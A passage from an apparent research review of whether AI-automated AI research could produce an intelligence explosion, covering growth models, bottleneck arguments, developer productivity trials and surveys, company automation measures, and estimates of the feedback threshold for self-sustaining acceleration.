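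For singular growth, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen in 1985. In his example, AI systems do the research that keeps Moore's law going, and they run on the chips they help to improve. The first doubling of computing speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

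2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computing speed would be infinite after 4 years. Each round doubles the speed, so the explosion comes entirely from the rounds getting shorter.

Generation times can shrink towards zero without producing a singularity if they shrink too slowly. If each generation lasts 12 months divided by its number, the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. About 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but the total time grows without limit as more are added, so there is never a singularity. In a second series, the first generation also lasts 12 months, but each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, and infinitely many fit into ten years. Yet the 2nd to 34th generations are longer in this series than in the first, so someone comparing only early generations would pick the wrong series as the explosive one.

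Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If generation times meet it, even a fixed gain per round is enough, and so are shrinking gains if their total has no limit. No gain per round is large enough to compensate for generation times that don't meet it.

Real generation times very probably have a minimum. If Solomonoff's researchers could never finish a round in less than three months, computing speed after four years would be 32 times its starting level rather than infinite. From then on it would grow exponentially, doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year. Davidson and colleagues' six-year result also gives the date of a singularity in a model, and a real process with a minimum generation time would have to depart from that model before the date arrived.

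Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the time each round of improvement takes, so the percentage growth rate rises. This is the only super-exponential phase. Once rounds are as short as they can get, progress becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling, as on an S-curve. Progress in the third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount instead, progress in that phase would be linear.

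How fast the third phase could be depends on which loops drive it. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower ones don't advance, so a company can't shorten its generation time to seconds just by having a model rewrite its scaffold. Forethought puts the theoretical maximum speed at about 100 times the recent pace, which would double effective compute roughly every day, but says technical or human limits could keep progress well below that rate.

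### Work that AI cannot speed up

The results of these models depend mostly on the assumption of full automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply to AI the economist William Baumol's observation that activities whose productivity hardly improves take up a growing share of costs as everything else gets cheaper. A string quartet, for example, still needs four players. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

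In AI research, a few tasks that remain slow could have the same effect. If AI can't speed up a share s of the work and does the rest m times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/m)

If s is 10%, doing the rest 10 times as fast makes the whole process 5.3 times as fast. Doing the rest 100 times as fast raises the overall speed-up to 9.2, and 1,000 times as fast raises it to 9.9. The overall speed-up can never exceed 10, as Thorstad also points out.

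This limit also weakens the argument for compounding, because once research is close to ten times as fast, further gains in efficiency add almost nothing to the research effort. The exponent r then falls back towards 1 − β, as if the number of researchers were fixed. So any fixed share of work that needs people, however small, eventually stops the acceleration. But a small enough share would allow a great deal of progress first. If it were 1%, research could become almost 100 times as fast.

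The usual reply is that the share of tasks AI can't do will shrink as AI becomes more capable. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10-fold to 20-fold and then 40-fold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also lets capability gains extend the range of tasks AI can do. So the disagreement is mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and showing that some are hard to automate today doesn't resolve it.

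Besides tasks, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists compute for experiments and data for training as constraints that may slow software progress. A company with a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips can't run a thousand times as many experiments. Better algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs, and *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that very capable AI researchers might learn enough from small models to design large ones. The Chinchilla correction is a reason for caution about this, since developers had partly drawn the wrong lesson from models that were too small.

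Charles Jones, one of the three economists, has since taken a middle position. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. He notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive.

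### Diminishing returns and physical limits

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and he uses population growth as a warning. In a well-known 1960 model of hyperbolic growth, the world's population becomes infinite in 2026, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

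Defenders of these models can accept the example. Ord argues that a hyperbola can describe part of a process well before it breaks down, just as an exponential can describe the start of an S-curve. Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair when the claim concerns many orders of magnitude, but it has less force against the claim that AI could fit several years of progress into one. That would need only a temporary period of strong feedback, or a large one-off speed-up without compounding. Thorstad himself says weaker economic claims merit serious consideration.

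Thorstad also argues that AI researchers can't escape diminishing returns, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever works on it. He is right that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement, but the supply of AI labour grows over the same rounds. The Jones equation already includes both effects, so he would need to show that β is greater than λ to rule out an explosion. His objection is harder to answer if β rises as AI research matures. The equation treats β as a constant, but there is little evidence that it stays constant over the range of progress an explosion would cover.

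How long progress could compound depends partly on how far away the physical limits are. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, which leaves little room to shrink them. Forethought estimates that software efficiency could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or roughly 40 doublings. Five of those orders of magnitude come from its assumption that training the first AI to match top human experts would take 10^29 FLOP, compared with about 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning. The other seven are an estimate of how far software could surpass the human brain's efficiency, which Forethought considers very uncertain.

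If the estimate is even roughly right, physical limits wouldn't stop an explosion early. But the gain in capability might be smaller than 12 powers of ten suggests. Forethought equates it to about four jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

This conversion bears on Thorstad's last objection, that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. He cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

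Part of the answer is that Elo ratings are logarithms, so the straight line in chess depends on the choice of scale. Ord adds that changing to a logarithmic scale can't remove a singularity, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. This defends the mathematical claim that an explosion could happen, but it gives much less reason to think the explosion would be large, since any real process would stop at a finite level. In the r = 1.2 example, A reaches 100,000 after nine years, but its base-10 logarithm is only 5. If usefulness follows the logarithm and growth stops there, even an explosion in efficiency could have a fairly modest effect on what AI systems can do.

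### Friction inside AI companies

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI systems are becoming central to the development of their successors and predicts rapid progress in the short term. But he expects friction to keep the long-run trend "more linear than exponential".

One reason is that AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, while leading researchers have to make many ideas work together without harming the model elsewhere. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model after pre-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. This is the argument about tasks that AI can't do, and the same reply applies. Lambert also remembers the excitement about AutoML, which tried to automate neural network design, when he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his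 job. AutoML could only search through options that people had specified, whereas current systems can also write code and run experiments, so its failure is weak evidence about what they can do.

Lambert argues that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but that few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could for 300 or 400. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. In Jones's equation, this means a low λ. With λ = 0.7, a hundred times as many agents do 25 times as much research. With λ = 0.3, they do only four times as much, and the loop can explode only if β is below 0.3.

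This objection is serious for the standard model, in which better algorithms help by letting a company run more AI researchers at once on the same chips. It matters less if the gains make each researcher faster, as in Solomonoff's example, because one researcher working twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Developers can use efficiency gains to run more researchers or faster ones, though probably not equally well.

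Lambert also expects people to keep control over how companies allocate their compute, since executives are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth to AI systems for unsupervised experiments. He doesn't consider this a large source of friction, but if every new training run had to wait for a human decision, that would set a minimum generation time.

This friction weakens compounding, but it doesn't necessarily make progress linear. In the equation, linear growth requires r = 0, so β must equal 1 + λ. With λ = 0.7, β would have to be 1.7, meaning each doubling of efficiency would cut a team's percentage progress by 69%. Lambert gives no figures that would imply such a steep fall. His prediction is much easier to defend if he means progress on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, where roughly exponential growth in effective compute already appears as a straight line. In that case,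 his forecast could be right even if efficiency kept growing exponentially, as in the middle column of the first table.

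## Trials and company measurements of AI in AI research

To apply the models of self-improvement to real companies, forecasters need to know how much AI already speeds up research. Estimates from trials, surveys, tests of AI agents and company records range from a slowdown to a 52-fold speed-up, mostly because they measure different things.

### Randomised trials of software developers

Most early studies found that AI tools made programmers much more productive. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out two weaknesses in these studies. Some set artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, and others counted output such as lines of code, which can rise without anyone getting more done.

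A METR trial measured how long people took to do real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. After they had described each task and forecast how long it would take, a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for it. This order prevented them from choosing tasks to suit the tool.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had forecast that it would cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Expert economists had predicted a 39% cut, and expert machine learning researchers 38%.

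The slowdown result is now dated, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Fewer than half had previously used the main editing tool. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the setting contributed to the slowdown, and warned that later models might well speed up the same developers. The gap of about 40 percentage points between how AI affected the developers' speed and how they thought it did matters more today, because much of the newer evidence consists of people's beliefs.

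METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish a speed-up. METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

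A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI cuts the time by 80% on a quarter of the work and by 5% on the rest. The average saving is about 24%, but if developers withhold that quarter of the work, the trial will measure only 5%.

Developers also struggled to say how long each task had taken when they ran an agent in the background, because they often worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions that deliberately favour large gains, it estimates a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data overall. A 20% speed-up would be useful, but it is far below the multiples that many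 developers report.

### What workers report

Surveys avoid the selection problem in the trials because respondents don't have to give up AI. But they rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which can be mistaken. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the wording.

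Gains in speed and gains in value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends four and a half days on her usual work without AI, then half a day using AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken five days by hand. Her week's output would have taken nine and a half days without AI, so she could truthfully report working 1.9 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than half a day of her usual work, AI hasn't increased the value of her week's output. Value is the better measure for forecasting AI progress, although it is harder for people to estimate.

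Respondents to one of the value questions estimated the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. The 2025 figure is suspicious because METR's first trial measured a slowdown at about that time. The survey respondents and trial participants were different groups, so both results could be right. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

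METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It found public output for only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR still considers the averages plausible, but thinks respondents might have given lower figures if they had thought about the questions longer.

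### Agents on unpublished research questions

Helping a programmer is also different from doing research, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. Each paper's authors, who had already spent months on the question, graded the result like a conference submission. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables has changed in character.

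The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra computing power for experiments. They managed all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

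The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests, often on data they had hand-picked or generated artificially. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, for many of the same reasons the human graders later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

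When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent failed in much the same way, but it had the opposite problem with its budget, which it used up in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Perhaps the largest uncertainty is how much of an AI company's progress depends on this kind of open-ended research. If most progress comes from steadily improving a known score, the failures matter less.

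Agents do far better when there is a score to improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

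Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The models improved on this test, but Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher went wrong. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

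### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure covers production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders give a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

Neither figure is a share of working time. If writing code used to take up a fifth of an engineer's week, handing all of it to AI would make the engineer at most 1.25 times as productive. The number of lines is also a poor guide to productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

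In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's findings on overestimation. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and judged it weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

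Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

A threefold speed-up cuts a 100-minute program to about 33 minutes, while a 52-fold speed-up cuts it to about 2. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it does not represent a real-world training speed-up. The test is good evidence that Claude has become much better at a well-defined optimisation task.

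In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale that Epoch AI developed and Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

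According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on Claude's assessment of Claude's work. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. This seems too strong, because the index measures who does the work rather than how fast the company progresses. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', so they could at least check the ratings.

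OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it. Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks in the 4- to 8-hour range. OpenAI also published its spending on coding agents. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's use rises from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day in late August. At that rate, the median researcher would use about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The company evidently thinks the agents are worth paying for, but its spending doesn't measure the research results.

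Measures closer to the results have risen much less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads. Their study covers software in general, and an AI laboratory may turn code into results more effectively. But in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That finding deserves particular weight because Anthropic has published some of the largest speed-up figures in the field.

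### How a tenfold speed-up shrinks

Under the earlier formula for work that AI can't speed up, a large gain on particular tasks can have a small overall effect. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of that work ten times as fast. The first 50 days become 5, but the other 50 stay the same, so the project takes 55 days:

100 / 55 ≈ 1.8

The project is therefore only 1.8 times as fast. The table gives other cases, including the limit if AI did its part instantly.

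| Share of time that AI speeds up | That part 3x as fast | 10x as fast | 52x as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.3x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 80% | 2.1x | 3.6x | 4.6x | 5x |
| 95% | 2.7x | 6.9x | 14.6x | 20x |

If AI speeds up only the tasks that take up half of research time, raising that speed-up from 10 to 52 times adds little to the overall pace. Extending a tenfold speed-up from 50% to 80% of research time almost doubles the overall speed-up. At this stage, increasing the share of research that AI can do therefore matters more than setting another record on the training-code task.

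Anthropic's index offers a rough illustration, if its shares correspond to working time. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads takes people a tenth as long as before, the roughly 64% where it collaborates takes two thirds as long, and the remaining 10% takes the same time. All the work then takes about 55% as long, which is again a speed-up of 1.8 times. These savings are invented, but they show that Claude could be involved in 90% of the work without doubling the speed of research.

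In practice, the slowest part of the work also changes. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. Employees also have more ideas and early projects than the company can pursue. Companies can automate review, and Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so they help but don't yet replace human reviewers.

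Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress, because much of that progress comes from additional computing power. In the earlier estimates that fitted the observed rate of progress, better algorithms accounted for between about a third and three fifths of it. If research became 1.8 times as fast and algorithms improved in proportion, while compute kept growing as before, capabilities would improve about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

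On the same assumptions, research would have to become roughly 2.7 to 4.2 times as fast to double the pace of progress. The fourfold output that Anthropic's researchers reported would be about enough. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling, which suggests that the researchers overestimated their gains or that much of the extra output did not lead to better models. The calculation is too rough to determine which. It does show that employees can find AI enormously useful while the company's progress speeds up by much less than a factor of two.

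### One-off speed-ups and compounding

A fixed speed-up doesn't change the shape of progress, as in Ord's example of faster research. A company that gained 10 points a year on some measure of capability would gain 18 every year if AI made its progress 1.8 times as fast.

If each year's progress also raised the next year's gain by 20%, the company would gain 18 points in the first year, 21.6 in the second and 25.9 in the third. After two years, the totals would be 36 points with a fixed multiple and 39.6 with a rising one. These would be hard to tell apart with today's measures. After five years, the totals would be 90 and 134.

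Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. In its account, people would spend most of their time setting direction while Claude did the rest, so each person could steer much more work. That would be a large speed-up, but it would not necessarily compound. People would still have to set direction, and any fixed share of human work eventually stops the acceleration unless AI takes over some of that work too or makes better use of the direction people give.

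In METR's survey, reported gains rose from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times a year later. That looks more like compounding, but gains can also rise for a while as people adopt the tools and learn to use them. The share of code that Claude writes went from a few per cent to over 80% in little more than a year. Neither that share nor the 26% figure on Anthropic's index can rise above 100%. One would expect either figure to rise steeply during adoption, whether or not each model speeds up the arrival of the next.

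Cunningham and colleagues convert reported gains into a rough estimate of the feedback, which is below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They would prefer direct measurements, so they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. In a later note for METR, two of them write that companies had released a lot of useful data in the previous six months but could release much more. If a company's algorithmic efficiency grew at an ever faster rate without extra staff or chips, that would be much better evidence of compounding than another rise in the share of code AI writes.

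## Estimates of whether the feedback is strong enough

To judge whether AI progress will compound, a forecaster needs to know how much AI helps researchers, how much progress the extra research produces, and how much that progress improves the next model. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined these three quantities to estimate whether AI's own contribution could keep progress speeding up while human labour and compute stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

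### Three terms that must multiply to more than one

In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. Cunningham and colleagues scale capability so that the second term is roughly the proportional rise in research effort for each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third term is then the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e.

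Suppose the return to research is 1, the third term is 6.5, and each ECI point raises research effort by 9%. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which raise research effort by 48%. But with a return of 1, research effort must double for the next doubling of efficiency to happen as quickly as the last. AI provides about half of the extra effort needed, so each doubling takes longer than the one before unless the company adds people or chips.

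The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both have been growing steadily. Research effort includes staff, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues average the three growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. These weights are correct if companies divide their budgets efficiently. The method also uses the record of human research to predict what extra research by AI would achieve.

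Nobody has a good measurement of the second term. A trial could compare research teams using one model with teams using a slightly better one, but existing trials compare AI with no AI. A rough, indirect estimate comes from multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by the 15% to 30% of extra inference compute that one ECI point is worth. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for one point to raise research effort by 15%.

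The third term comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. It assumes that a better algorithm is worth as much as the compute it saves. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the best-measured term, but the estimate is too high for a company with fixed compute if many algorithmic gains depend on training at a larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest.

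### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They use the same rate for staff and for experimental compute, so the return to research is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. With 6.5 for the third term, self-sustaining acceleration requires the second term to exceed

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15% more research productivity per ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

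They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Their calculation starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code. Studies up to then had found no clear gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. With this estimate, the product of the three terms is a little under 0.6.

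This estimate is probably too high as an average. Anthropic's staff may have overstated their gains, as Anthropic expected. They also reported on their own output, which is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If people supply a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3% per point. The calculation also combines two models, since the staff described their work with Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

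An average could also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing. If the first 8 of the 16 points had brought no gain and the last 8 all of it, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. In a note for METR, two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

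### How the threshold depends on algorithmic progress

If yearly algorithmic progress is tenfold, as Ho estimates, instead of threefold, and the other inputs stay the same, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold then falls to 1 / (2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues do not report this result, which was calculated here from the formula.

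The formula also has a form that is easier to check against observed progress:

threshold = growth of research effort / ECI points per year from better algorithms

Growth here is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so tripling counts as 1.1. The table applies this to the combinations from the earlier breakdown of a year's progress, with research effort tripling in every case.

| ECI points per factor of e | Efficiency growth per year | Points per year from algorithms | Threshold per ECI point |
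|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 2.1x | 4.8 | 23% |
| 6.5 | 3x | 7.1 | 15% |
| 6.5 | 10x | 15.0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3x | 4.4 | 25% |
| 4 | 6x | 7.2 | 15% |
| 4 | 10x | 9.2 | 12% |

Only the combination of 6.5 points and tenfold growth puts the threshold below 9%. That combination also fits the observed rate of progress worst, given fivefold growth in training compute. The three combinations that fit best have thresholds of 23%, 15% and 12%. The reversal becomes more plausible if training compute has recently grown much more slowly, as Epoch AI suggests for the year to early 2026. Better algorithms would then account for nearly all of the recent progress.

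Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out of their calibration because they don't know how much companies spend on such inference and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024. But anyone who updates efficiency growth to tenfold should update research effort too. Suppose inference made up 10% of research spending and grew 100-fold over a year while the other inputs tripled. Research effort would then grow 4.3-fold, and the threshold would rise from 7% to nearly 10%, which is again slightly above the estimated response.

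Better algorithms take time to follow a sudden jump in research effort, so dividing one year's growth in efficiency by the same year's growth in effort would make the return to research look too low.

### Earlier estimates of the return to research

If AI did all the research, doubling efficiency would double the supply of researchers. The second and third terms would then multiply to 1, if we ignore any change in the researchers' quality and any shortage of compute for experiments. Progress would accelerate whenever the return to research was above 1, so earlier studies focused on that number.

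In Jones's equation, the return to research is λ (the benefit of adding researchers) divided by β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). Like the exponent r, it exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, but the two are otherwise different numbers:

r = 1 + β × (return − 1)

With a return of 1.4 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.1 instead, r is only 1.04 and each doubling takes 3% less time than the last. An estimate of the return alone can therefore indicate whether fully automated research would accelerate, but not how quickly it would do so.

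Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the return for several kinds of software. For chess, they measured how far the computing power needed to play at a given level fell across successive versions of the open-source program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They had less data for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (a method of optimisation) and SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default return of about 1.25 based on these results.

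*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects other estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast efficiency doubled in various software fields with how fast research inputs grew, and put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) and Ho and Whitfill (2025) made further estimates for computer vision and language models.

| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
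|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | – | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | – | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | – | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | – | 0.25–3.10 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several software fields | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
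| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include values above and below 1. They also depend on what counts as an input. Erdil and colleagues point out that a researcher could compare progress in chess programs with the number of people working on the best ones, or with the number writing game-playing programs of any kind. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster, so counting only that group makes the return look lower.

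*Efficiency vs Capability* gives the newest estimate, 1.07, which has the same problem. The paper compares annual growth of about 2.5-fold in efficiency with about 2.4-fold in laboratory staff. Also counting experimental compute as an input would lower the estimate to 0.8.

Smooth trends make estimation even harder. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy and found that research effort and productivity had risen together so steadily that 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could estimate the ratio more precisely, at about 0.25, but only by assuming that research effort raised productivity at all, for which the data gave only weak evidence. AI has a much shorter record, and its inputs and outputs have also risen together.

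*Efficiency vs Capability* adds another condition, that the share of research tasks needing people must shrink fast enough. Its central estimate is that this share shrinks at 3.45 times the required rate, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of its simulations. The 49% is the share of plausible input values that lead to an explosion, not the probability of one.

The estimate for the added condition uses METR's time horizon and assumes that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The 60% comes from the lengths of only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, so it is weak evidence about the long projects that make up much of AI research.

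### Whether AI researchers would run short of experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute, to find out how far a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back extra AI researchers. It uses the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus applied to the wider economy. An elasticity above 1 means that more researchers can keep making up for a lack of compute, while one below 1 means that a fixed supply of compute caps research effort.

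The invented figures below start with equal contributions from labour and compute, then add researchers while compute stays the same.

| Researchers | Research effort, elasticity of 2 | Research effort, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 2.0 |

If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on fixed compute would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

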